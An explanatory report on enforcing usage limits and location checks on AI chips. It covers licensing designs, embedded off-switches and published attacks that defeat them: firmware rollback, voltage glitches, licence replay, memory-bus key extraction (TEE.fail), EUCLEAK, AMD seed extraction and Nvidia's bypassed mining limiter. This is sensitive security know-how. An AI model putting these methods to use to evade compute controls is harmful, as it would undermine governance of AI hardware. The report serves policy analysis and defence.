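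When the power goes off, the meter loses its count and the owner loses whatever remained of the licence. Wiping the meter therefore doesn't help the owner. But the owner must not be able to wipe the record of used licence numbers.

The design needs firmware verification, rollback protection, and non-volatile memory (memory that survives a loss of power) that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 that the chip has all three, since rollback protection needs such memory. Nvidia has not said how much of that memory is free.

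#### A bypassed signature check

If a bug defeats firmware verification, the owner can load firmware that leaves out the licence check. They can also replace the regulator's public key, which Petrie's design stores in the firmware, and issue their own licences.

EntrySign and the Supermicro flaws were bugs of this type in other components, and an attacker could exploit them with software alone. A physical attack can have the same result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply timed to coincide with the signature check. The whole limit depends on this check, and on a chip without protection, the glitch can make it wrongly pass.

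#### A return to old firmware

Every chip sold before licensing begins has validly signed firmware with no usage limit. Unless the chip's minimum firmware version is raised, the owner can reinstall that firmware. A factory can raise the minimum on new chips, but on chips already sold the owner has to do it. Petrie therefore wants the chip to include its minimum version in its attestation, so a regulator can confirm the change. If current attestation reports lack that field, the vendor would have to add it.

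The same problem arises whenever the vendor fixes a flaw in the licence check. The regulator could issue new licences only to chips whose minimum version has been raised, but an owner who is already using the flaw to run without licences would not need to comply.

#### A replayed licence record

If the record of used licences is stored in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save a copy, use up a licence and then restore the copy. The chip then treats the licence as unused. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

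Petrie's stronger option is to record each licence in spare one-way fuses. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has to last five years, a hundred fuses allow a new licence every 18 days, and ten allow one every six months. Longer licences weaken the limit even without a bug, because a stolen chip keeps working until its current licence runs out.

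The chip could instead request permission each time it starts. It would generate a random number, send it to the regulator and accept only a reply signed for that number, so it would need no record of past licences. But the limit would depend on the random-number generator. If a bug made the generator repeat a number, the owner could replay the old reply for that number. EntrySign showed that attackers can tamper with such a generator through other flaws.

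#### A meter or gate that fails

Petrie offers less against attacks on the meter and gate, because the defences depend on chip details that vendors don't publish. If the meter counts the ticks of one clock while the cores run on another, slowing the first makes each licence last longer. Comparing several clocks would expose the mismatch, but the chip must then penalise the owner, for example by discarding the rest of the licence. An owner might also find a way to use the chip without triggering the firmware's check of the meter against the allowance. Petrie would tie that check to operations that occur often and are hard to disable.

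Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, and a vendor could cheaply adapt them to meter usage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers this the weakest form of metering against a hostile owner. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already put a usage limit on GPUs, though for commercial reasons. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about 50%. On 18 February, an Nvidia spokesman said this was "not just a driver thing" and described a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS"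 (the card's start-up firmware), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

In March, less than a month after the limiter's release, Nvidia accidentally broke it with a development driver, version 470.05, containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the handshake made no difference because Nvidia had signed the driver, so the card accepted it as genuine. The driver had no expiry date, and copies were already circulating when Nvidia withdrew it. Some other checks still worked. Notebookcheck reported that the limit disappeared only on a computer's primary card with a display attached, while other cards still slowed down after a few minutes.

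Nvidia responded with a form of rollback protection. New RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would not work with any driver older than version 466.27, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse to block older start-up firmware, and that this blocked older drivers. Version 466.27 was newer than the flawed driver but had a lower number, so a check that compared only version numbers would have let the flawed driver through. Rollback protection therefore needs a separate count of security fixes. Cards already sold could still use the flawed driver.

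In late May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Mining programs then wore the limit down:

- On 15 August 2021, an update to the program NBMiner raised mining speed from 50% of the unrestricted rate to between 68% and 70%, as TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported.
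- On 7 May 2022, the company NiceHash released a program that restored 100% on most of the restricted cards, according to the Japanese journalist 絵踏 (2022). The test card in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* went from 77 million mining calculations a second to about 108–110 million. Two card models with a newer version of the limiter still held out.
- On 19 May 2022, NiceHash reached 90% on those two models as well, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

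Some miners didn't need to break the limiter because they could use the capacity it withheld from Ethereum to mine a second currency. Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using GPU mining, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported.

Outsiders therefore partly bypassed the limiter in less than six months and fully bypassed it in about fourteen. These attackers were software developers, and an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day when the limiter first failed. A laboratory that wants to unlock AI chips would have more to gain and could also attack the hardware.

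Nvidia's limiter is only a partial precedent for offline licensing. It had to recognise one kind of work and leave everything else alone, which gave miners something to disguise or work around. Offline licensing counts all work alike, so Petrie expected it to be simpler to build. The accidental driver release is a more direct warning, because a licensed chip would also run any firmware its vendor signs, including a test version that skips the licence check.

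Regulators may still come to want limits that distinguish between kinds of work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic because it would also stop unrelated work on the same system. It proposes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when needed. Such a limit would need to be much harder to fool than Nvidia's.

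### Thousands of switches in one chip

In the firmware design, one successful attack on a single check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the usage limit across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data packets, and stops working when its own allowance reaches zero.

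Each block obtains permission separately and has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit, then adds to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit. After a restart, the block generates a new number, so old licences no longer work. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

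This is a dead man's switch, and it avoids most of the problems in the firmware design. The blocks run no firmware that an owner could forge or roll back, and they keep no record that an owner could restore.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, so each block would need just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, and Petrie estimates they would take up about 0.5% of the die area.

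#### Why there is no device secret to steal

The blocks hold only a public key, which can check licences but not create them, so an attacker who photographs the circuit or studies its power consumption learns nothing that helps to unlock it. But chip identity and location depend on a secret inside every chip.

Without a secret, a random number doesn't show which chip produced it, a problem Petrie does not discuss. An approved customer could submit numbers from smuggled chips in place of its own. The authority would then unknowingly license the smuggled chips, though it could still cap how many chips ran at once. To prevent this substitution, each chip would have to sign its blocks' numbers with its device key, and the link between licence and chip would then be only as secure as that key.

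#### Why one glitch is not enough

A voltage glitch that bypasses one block unlocks only the logic that block controls. To use the chip properly, an attacker has to bypass most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. If a single glitch had a 99.9% chance of bypassing each block, independently of the others, it would bypass all 10,000 blocks about once in 22,000 attempts.

Real glitches might work better than this, because blocks that share a power supply don't fail independently. Petrie proposes randomising when each block makes its check and adding detectors that wipe a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance. Nobody has measured how well these countermeasures would work across thousands of blocks. An attacker might also open the blocks a few at a time, if the opened blocks stayed open while the attacker worked on the rest.

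#### Flaws common to every block

Ten thousand copies of one circuit protect against separate failures, but not against a bug in the circuit's design, because every copy shares it. If the signature checker accepted a malformed licence, such as one consisting entirely of zeros, the same file would open every block on every chip of that model. The vendor couldn't fix this with an update, because the fault would be in the silicon. A poor random-number generator would be just as serious. If it tended to start in the same state after each restart, an owner could collect a set of licences and reuse it.

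Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs on each chip, but each alternative has its own weakness. One design replaces the random number with a block identity and a counter in one-way memory. The counter would use about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Writing to that memory needs a high-voltage source outside the block, and Petrie concedes that an attacker might disable this source. If the block carried on after a failed write, its counter would not advance and the same licence would work repeatedly.

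In another design, the block and the authority share a secret key, which would remain secure against a quantum computer that could forge ordinary signatures. In a third, which uses no cryptography, they share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Both designs put secrets back on the chip, but if each block had its own secret, extracting one would unlock only that block.

Mixing designs helps only if useful work has to pass through more than one design. Otherwise, a flaw in one would free enough of the chip to be worth using.

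#### Work that avoids the gates

An owner can also leave the blocks alone and rewrite their programs to use parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for data and computation.

A simpler limit failed in this way on another Nvidia product, the CMP 170HX. This cryptocurrency-mining card has the same core architecture as the A100, but Nvidia slowed much of its arithmetic. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested a workaround from the open-source community. The card normally performed 32-bit arithmetic at about 1/32 of its theoretical speed. It reached about half its theoretical speed when programs did the same calculations without one heavily slowed operation. The workaround involved no licence or key, and the card was unmodified.

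The workaround did nothing for 64-bit arithmetic, which stayed at 1/64 of its theoretical speed or less. The most compressed version of a small language model processed prompts at 2.3 times its earlier speed, but no version Xing tested exceeded 45% of the speed the hardware should have reached. PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, would have needed extensive changes to benefit. A gap in a chip's usage limits may therefore restore only part of its performance and require a lot of new software. That would deter a casual buyer more than a state laboratory with thousands of chips and its own programmers.

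#### Theft of the authority's signing key

The licensing authority holds the private key that the blocks lack. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences for every chip that contains the matching public key, and the blocks would accept them all while working as designed.

The firmware design can recover more easily from a stolen signing key. Its copy of the public key is in the firmware, so the vendor can replace it with an update and raise the minimum version, provided that owners install the update. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so owners cannot substitute another key, but the authority cannot replace it either if the matching private key is stolen. Chips already built would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked.

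Petrie proposes that several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign a licence, and that different batches of chips should have different keys. Batch size matters because, if one buyer received a batch of 100,000 chips, a single stolen key could unlock enough for a full training run. O'Gara and colleagues give about that number of chips for training a single frontier system. Separate keys also add little protection if the authority stores them all in the same place. The authority needs backups too, because losing a key would permanently disable every chip that depends on it, and it must guard each backup against theft.

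Firmware licensing has a second master key, which the vendor uses to sign firmware. A thief, or a dishonest employee with access to the key, could use it to sign firmware that has no licence check. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to sign malware, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Those certificates were for Windows software, so the leak did not show that anyone could forge GPU firmware. The group also claimed to be selling a bypass for Nvidia's mining limiter, though Sims said in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that it might be bluffing.

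#### A design on paper

Nobody has built the embedded off-switch. Petrie calculated its size from published circuits, and no one has tested its claimed resistance to attack on a chip. Ansari classifies on-chip metering, including this design, as needing research and development because it has no working prototypes. Ansari also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A rival design puts one enforcement processor inside a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

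New chips with built-in enforcement of this general kind would also take years to displace older ones in frontier AI work. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work on them. The firmware version was meant to be used in the meantime, and Petrie thought in 2024 that a vendor could deploy it within a year. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

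### A broken limit can leave honest evidence

An owner who disables a usage limit gets the computing power at once, while one who falsifies usage reports has to keep deceiving the verifier for as long as the reports matter. On the earlier estimate of 2.9 million H100 chip-days for 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 unlocked chips would finish a training run of that size in 29 days, so a quarterly inspection might not find the fault until the run was over.

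Petrie and Aarne draw a related distinction for hardware. If a mechanism only verifies what chips have done, it is enough that tampering with many of them leaves traces. But a mechanism that has to guarantee what chips will do needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker gets past the limit.

An enforcement bug often doesn't affect the device key or the measurements, so the chip may still report accurately that something is wrong. How much a regulator could learn depends on the bug.

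| How the limit fails | What the owner gains | What honest attestation could show |
|---|---|---|
| The signature check accepts altered firmware | No limit | An unknown measurement, if the boot code still measures correctly |
| The chip returns to old signed firmware | No limit | The old version |
| The owner replays the licence record | Endless use of one licence | Approved firmware, but more work than the licences cover if a separate counter reports it |
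| Programs avoid the gates | Part of the chip's speed | Nothing unusual in the firmware |
| A thief signs licences with the authority's key | Unlimited licences | Approved firmware, but licences the authority never issued if the chip reports their numbers |

A clean firmware report doesn't guarantee that a usage limit is working, as Nvidia's mining limiter shows. Liu reports in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that the August 2021 bypass worked with Nvidia's latest drivers. Attestation would have confirmed that the cards were running genuine, up-to-date Nvidia software even while they mined well above the permitted speed. To detect the bypass, a verifier would have needed a trustworthy count of the mining work the cards did.

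Accurate evidence also reaches a regulator only if the owner lets the chip send it. Under a working licence scheme, owners have to stay in contact because their chips stop without new licences. An owner who has disabled the limit no longer has that reason to stay in contact, so a smuggler can disconnect the chip and keep using it.

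## What fails when a device key is extracted?

A smuggler who disconnects a chip leaves a gap in the regulator's records, but can fill it with a copy of the chip's device key. Any computer that holds the copy can sign evidence as that chip, include the regulator's fresh challenge, and report any firmware and workload the smuggler chooses, even while the chip is running in another country.

An owner may be able to copy a device key by exploiting a firmware bug, by observing memory traffic or electromagnetic emissions while the chip signs, or by having a laboratory probe the silicon. If the manufacturer generated its keys badly, the owner may be able to guess one. In every case, the verifier receives a valid signature when the owner signs with that key.

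### Which guarantees a copied key breaks

The verifier can no longer tell which chip it is dealing with, because its only proof of identity is a signature that a second device can now make. If the regulator keeps a register of chips, an attacker with one copied key can impersonate only one chip on it. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip lacks this protection. Researchers have already used a key from one AMD processor to impersonate other machines.

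The guarantee about firmware state fails too, because anyone with the extracted key can sign a report containing whatever measurements they choose. Nvidia's verifier downloads a list of expected measurements, so an owner who runs it can copy the values for the newest approved version into a forged report.

Usage reports fail in the same way. A hardware counter that the signing processor reads directly protects well against altered firmware, but not against a stolen key, because a forger with the key can sign a false report without reading the counter. The regulator also can't tell when the key was stolen, so it has to doubt every report that could have been signed after the theft.

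Licence enforcement can survive the extraction of a device key. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip checks licences against the regulator's public key, without using the device key. An owner who has copied the device key can't sign a licence, so the chip still stops when its allowance runs out.

That protection is weaker if the regulator uses evidence to decide who gets a licence. Suppose the regulator sends a new licence each month to every chip that passes a location check in Singapore. The owner moves a chip to Hainan and passes the check with the copied key. The regulator then issues a valid licence that names the chip. The owner forwards the file to Hainan, so the chip's limit no longer restrains the owner, even though it still works as designed.

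The same applies to the embedded off-switch if the authority relies on a device key to tie a licence request to a chip. An owner who has a registered chip's key can claim that the chip has restarted and obtain licences for several smuggled chips, unless the authority caps the number of licences per chip.

A limit fails directly if the stolen secret also authenticates the licences. This can happen when the chip and the authority share a secret key, because anyone who holds that key can write licences as well as check them.

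### A decoy that passes the location check

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy behind to answer the location challenges.

In the earlier example of a chip moved to Hainan, the helper device in Singapore failed the 10-millisecond check because it had to forward the challenge to the chip. With the chip's extracted key, the helper can sign the challenge itself. If it is 20 km from the landmark, the round trip through optical fibre takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the answer arrives well within the limit.

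A stricter limit on round-trip time doesn't help. A limit of 1 millisecond would place the answering device within 150 km of the landmark, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, but the decoy would still pass. More landmarks would only locate the decoy more precisely.

Decoys also need little hardware. An ordinary computer can store the keys of a thousand chips and respond to checks in place of all of them, so a data centre could appear to contain all its registered GPUs when it contained none.

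However, a decoy is useful only if the real chip survives the extraction. If the owner ruins a chip to get its key, the decoy stands in for a chip that can no longer compute. The key can't hide a different smuggled chip either, because each registered chip has to answer under its own identity. Suppose an owner attacks 1,000 registered chips, copies 900 keys without damaging the chips, and ruins the other 100 chips before getting their keys. The owner can move the 900, but has to explain why the other 100 no longer answer. Ruining a chip makes more sense when it reveals something useful against other chips, such as a secret they share or a less destructive way to extract their keys.

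### TEE.fail: keys from the memory bus

The clearest recent example of key extraction is *TEE.fail*, an October 2025 attack by Chuang, Seto and colleagues on trusted execution environments in server processors. These are the protected areas of a processor that confidential computing relies on. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. These environments keep much of their data in the server's main memory, outside the processor, so the processor encrypts it first.

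The team built an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker observe the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 and needed only second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also had to control the server's operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could observe. An intruder might struggle to get both physical access to the server and control of its operating system, but an owner has both from the start. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

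#### Why encryption did not hide the key

The processors encrypt memory deterministically. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the ciphertext depends on the data, the encryption key and the physical address. While the key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can't read the data but can recognise when it repeats.

That was enough to expose a signing key, because of how the signature scheme, ECDSA, works. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a fresh secret number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes

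s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

Here d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹ × (s × k − h) mod n

The software derives r by using successive pieces of k to look up entries in a table in memory. The team learned each piece of k by recognising which encrypted entry the software fetched. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

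Intel's version of SGX for personal computers resisted this by varying the encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 MB of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection in servers so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB. Intel has since discontinued the personal-computer version, partly for performance reasons. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in processors already sold, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

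#### From a stolen key to forged evidence

In Intel's scheme, each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its highest trust level, so the owner could not have prevented the attack by installing patches. They used it to certify their own signing keys, then signed reports for protected environments that did not exist. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as UpToDate.

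The team also used the stolen key to get past Nvidia's confidential computing checks. A remote verifier needs both a report from the processor about the protected virtual machine and a report from the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The team forged the processor's report and borrowed genuine GPU evidence from another computer. They could then run two applications, for programming notebooks and for chatting with a language model, without any protection while the attestation checks passed.

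The extracted attestation keys belonged to the host processor, not to the GPU. The Nvidia evidence carried a valid signature because a real GPU had produced it. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the attack recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software. That key was also not the one AMD's Secure Processor uses to sign attestation reports.

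A register of device keys still exposes evidence borrowed from another GPU, which limits the damage to chip rules. But an owner with the host processor's key could forge any statement that processor makes about its GPUs, including the one that binds a GPU to its machine. Usage records from software in a protected virtual machine would be equally unreliable.

The interposer itself would not work on the main memory of a GPU like the H100, because that memory sits inside the GPU's package and has no slot where a device could be inserted.

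Chuang and colleagues also showed that protecting the attestation key would not be enough. They attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose servers all keep the same master key inside SGX. They extracted a private key other than the attestation key directly from one server's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. A licensing scheme that stored a common secret on every server would face the same danger.

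### What vendors do not promise to resist

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw it had to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on 28 October, Intel acknowledged that the research covered its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but said the work did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same day, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Both companies had responded the same way to similar attacks on older memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

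This position makes sense for customers who rent servers from a large cloud provider, whose guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the memory slots. It made less sense for the blockchain services that Chuang and colleagues studied, because those services let anyone join with their own hardware and relied on attestation to keep participants honest.

Chip rules have the same problem, because a valid attestation report contains no information about the building that houses the server. Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, points out that the attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud data centre or a garage.

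Nvidia's confidential computing has a similar limit, which Tee and Happel trace to the company's white paper. A vendor could therefore keep every security promise it has made and still sell a chip whose owner can extract the key. A regulator that wants protection against owners has to specify it and have someone test for it.

Some services responded to TEE.fail by requiring proof that a processor is in a trusted cloud data centre, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure locations. A regulator can't get proof of location from a timing check signed with the device key, because a stolen key defeats the check. The proof has to come from someone other than the owner, such as an inspector.

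### EUCLEAK: a leak in certified security chips

TEE.fail used a kind of attack that the vendors had not promised to resist. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK in September 2024. It affected security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, used in YubiKey 5 login devices and many other products. Unlike the TEE.fail targets, these chips are mainly meant to keep keys from anyone who physically holds the chip.

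The leak came from the same part of ECDSA. The time Infineon's software took to compute k⁻¹ depended on the numbers involved, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the differences. From these, Roche could work out k and then the private key. An attacker with that key can make a working copy of the login device.

Roche's equipment cost roughly $11,000. He needed the device for only a few minutes to take measurements. The computation that followed took about a day, though he thought more engineering could reduce it to less than an hour. An attacker also has to open the device's casing to reach the chip. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work that NCC Group, a security consultancy, began in late 2024 to reproduce the attack, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory.

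The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. In that time, by Roche's count, Infineon's chips had passed about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for security products. Evaluators at those levels test for leaks through power use and emissions. Certification therefore shows only that a chip resisted the tests its evaluators thought to run. That is still better evidence than there is for an untested design, and nothing suggests that anyone had exploited the flaw earlier. But a regulator that required certified roots of trust in AI chips should expect some keys to leak.

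Infineon patched its software, and Kondziela notes that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable. The patch did not help people who owned an older YubiKey, because its firmware cannot be updated.

An owner could easily exploit a similar leak in an AI chip, because the chip has to sign a report whenever it receives a challenge, and the owner can send as many challenges as they like while measuring. A large GPU is electrically noisier than a small security chip, which may make the measurements harder, but the owner can reduce that noise by leaving the main computing cores idle.

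### How the depth of the leak decides the damage

Not every stolen secret ruins a chip for good. DICE derives each stage's secret from the previous secret and a hash of the stage's code, so the second stage, C₂, receives

S₂ = F(S₁, H(C₂))

If a bug in C₂ lets an owner copy S₂, the owner can also get every later secret, but can't recover S₁ because F is a one-way function.

The vendor can respond by fixing the bug and releasing new code, C₂′. The chip now derives

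S₂′ = F(S₁, H(C₂′))

The owner doesn't know S₁, so they can't calculate the chip's new secret, S₂′, which nobody has copied. The first stage can certify the key derived from S₂′. A verifier that accepts this new key and refuses the old one can trust the chip again.

The update helps only if it changes the leaking stage or an earlier one. If the vendor changed only C₃, the new secret would be F(S₂, H(C₃′)). The owner already has S₂ and can hash the new firmware, so they could calculate the new secret too.

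A leak of the fused secret S₀ is permanent because no update can replace S₀. The owner can use S₀ to calculate every secret for every firmware version, including versions the vendor has not yet written.

This reasoning assumes that the owner copied the secret through a bug that the update removes. If the owner instead measured it through the memory bus or the chip's emissions, they can measure the new key the same way after the update. The vendor would also have to remove the leak, and updates can't remove some leaks, for example the one TEE.fail exploits.

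#### AMD's versioned keys

AMD's processors show why depth matters in practice. In early versions of SEV, each chip signed its reports with one permanent key. An owner could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and forge reports for any firmware version, and AMD could not replace the key.

For SEV-SNP, AMD tied the key to the firmware's version number. As *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes, the boot ROM starts from a fused root seed, T₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

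Tᵢ₋₁ = Hash(Tᵢ)

In simplified form, version 3 firmware gets its secret from T₃. Whoever has T₃ can calculate T₂, T₁ and T₀ by hashing it further, but can't reverse the hash to reach T₄. If version 3 leaks its secret, the vendor can release version 4 and verifiers can stop accepting anything older.

This worked against a serious flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 in how its Milan processors decrypt firmware. The flaw lets an owner run their own code in the Secure Processor. AMD could not remove it because it is in the boot ROM, so it released firmware with a higher version number instead. After that, an owner who exploited the flaw obtained only the seed for the lowest version, which a careful verifier would reject.

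In 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted the root seed itself. Milan prevents later code from reading the secret fuses but not from altering them, which was enough to reveal the seed. With the seed, an owner can forge reports for every version, including ones AMD has not released, so raising the version number again would not help.

AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because an attacker would first have to exploit a vulnerability that was already public. That gives a regulator little assurance, because Milan has no rollback protection for this firmware and an owner can reinstall the vulnerable version at any time.

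The researchers suggest that AMD could derive keys from measurements of the firmware, as DICE does, so that modified firmware would produce the wrong keys. AMD would lose some flexibility, because newer firmware could no longer derive the keys of older versions, and several releases could not share one version number. But a DICE-like design would fail just as completely if an owner extracted its fused secret.

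#### The H100's keys

Nvidia's H100 also keeps secrets at different levels. If published reconstructions of its design are correct, a leak would have the following consequences.

| Leaked secret | What the owner could forge | Effect of a firmware update |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation Key | Any report from this chip, while verifiers accept the key | Replaces the key, if the update changes firmware that the key depends on |
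| Fused secret behind the Attestation Key | The same, under each new Attestation Key | None, because the owner can calculate the new key |
| Device Identity Key | Certificates for keys that the owner created, and so any report | None |

When a vendor announces that "an attestation key" has leaked, a regulator therefore also needs to know which key it was, what the chip derives from it, and whether the chip can derive a replacement key from a secret that is still safe.

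### Has anyone extracted a key from an AI chip?

No published work shows anyone extracting a device key from a data-centre GPU or other AI accelerator. TEE.fail extracted keys from host processors, EUCLEAK from small security chips, and the Milan attack from a server processor.

Tee and Happel argue only that an owner could "potentially" extract a GPU's keys. They name focused ion beams, which can cut into a chip and alter its wiring, and laser scanning microscopes, which can reveal what a circuit is doing. Both are established laboratory tools, but neither of the studies cited for them tested a data-centre GPU. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key.

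The lack of a public attack is weak evidence that the keys are safe. Nvidia's design is proprietary, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how the lack of public specifications makes security analysis difficult. Experiments are also expensive because they can destroy the chips. A smuggler or an intelligence agency that extracted a key would have strong reason to keep it secret.

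Until recently, owners also had little reason to try extracting a GPU's device key. Few rules depended on the key, and even Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses cryptographic attestation only on the newest GPU generations. If governments make location checks a condition of export, a copied key will become far more valuable to smugglers.

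## Which attacks need work on every chip, and which break a whole model at once?

When someone breaks the root of trust in one AI chip, the harm to a governance regime depends largely on how much work it takes to break the next one. The flaw is usually present in every chip of the model, because a manufacturer puts the same boot ROM into every chip of a given design, but the work needed to exploit it varies. The owner of 10,000 flawed chips might need a day of laboratory work on each, a few minutes with a cable on each, or one script that runs on all of them overnight.

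In a per-device attack, the owner has to repeat physical work on every chip. A class break, once developed, works on every chip of a model with almost no further effort or expense per chip. Both can exploit a flaw that no update can fix, so knowing that a flaw is "unpatchable" isn't enough to tell which kind of attack it allows.

### A glitch on every console

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, to resist attacks by its own buyers. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, each software layer had separate protection, and the encryption keys changed between versions. An attacker who broke one version could not decrypt or run the next. The exception was the boot ROM of the console's security processor, which Microsoft could not change after manufacture. Microsoft kept this code small, at about 19 KB according to Semiconductor Engineering's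 *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and protected it with random delays, repeated checks and circuits that monitor for irregular power.

The Xbox One's security design went unbroken for 12 years. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that uses two voltage glitches during a single start-up. One stops the boot ROM from switching on the processor's memory protection, and the other makes the processor jump to code the attacker supplied. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," Gaasedelen said in his talk (Pure Xbox, 2026). *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the attacker can then load unsigned software at every level, including the operating system, and decrypt the console's firmware.

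Every 2013 Xbox One has the flaw, but exploiting it is hard and opens only one console at a time. The attack needs two glitches to succeed in the same start-up. Each succeeds about 1% of the time, so the attack works in about 1 start-up in 10,000. Finding settings that achieved even that rate took millions of trial runs. The attacker also has to remove capacitors from the circuit board and attach a microcontroller, as TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* explained.

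Bliss does not work on the later Xbox One S or One X, so even a flaw in silicon may affect only some hardware revisions. A regulator with a register of AI chips should therefore record each chip's revision, because two chips sold under the same product name may not share a flaw.

A similar attack on an AI chip would take more work against a usage limit than against a device key. An owner needs to succeed only once to get the device key. But the effect of a glitch ends when the chip restarts, so an owner who glitches past a licence check has to leave the equipment attached and succeed again at every start.

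The work per device may also fall over time. TechSpot reported speculation that developers might turn Bliss into something like a modchip, a small add-on board that would produce the glitches automatically. Someone would still have to fit a board to every console, but they would not need to be an expert.

### A cable on every device

Some of Nvidia's Tegra mobile processors, including the Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch, also had a boot ROM flaw. The flaw is in recovery mode, which manufacturers use to restore devices that won't start normally and in which the boot ROM accepts data over USB. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242* describes a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it and overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker can use this to run their own code before the chip has checked any signature.

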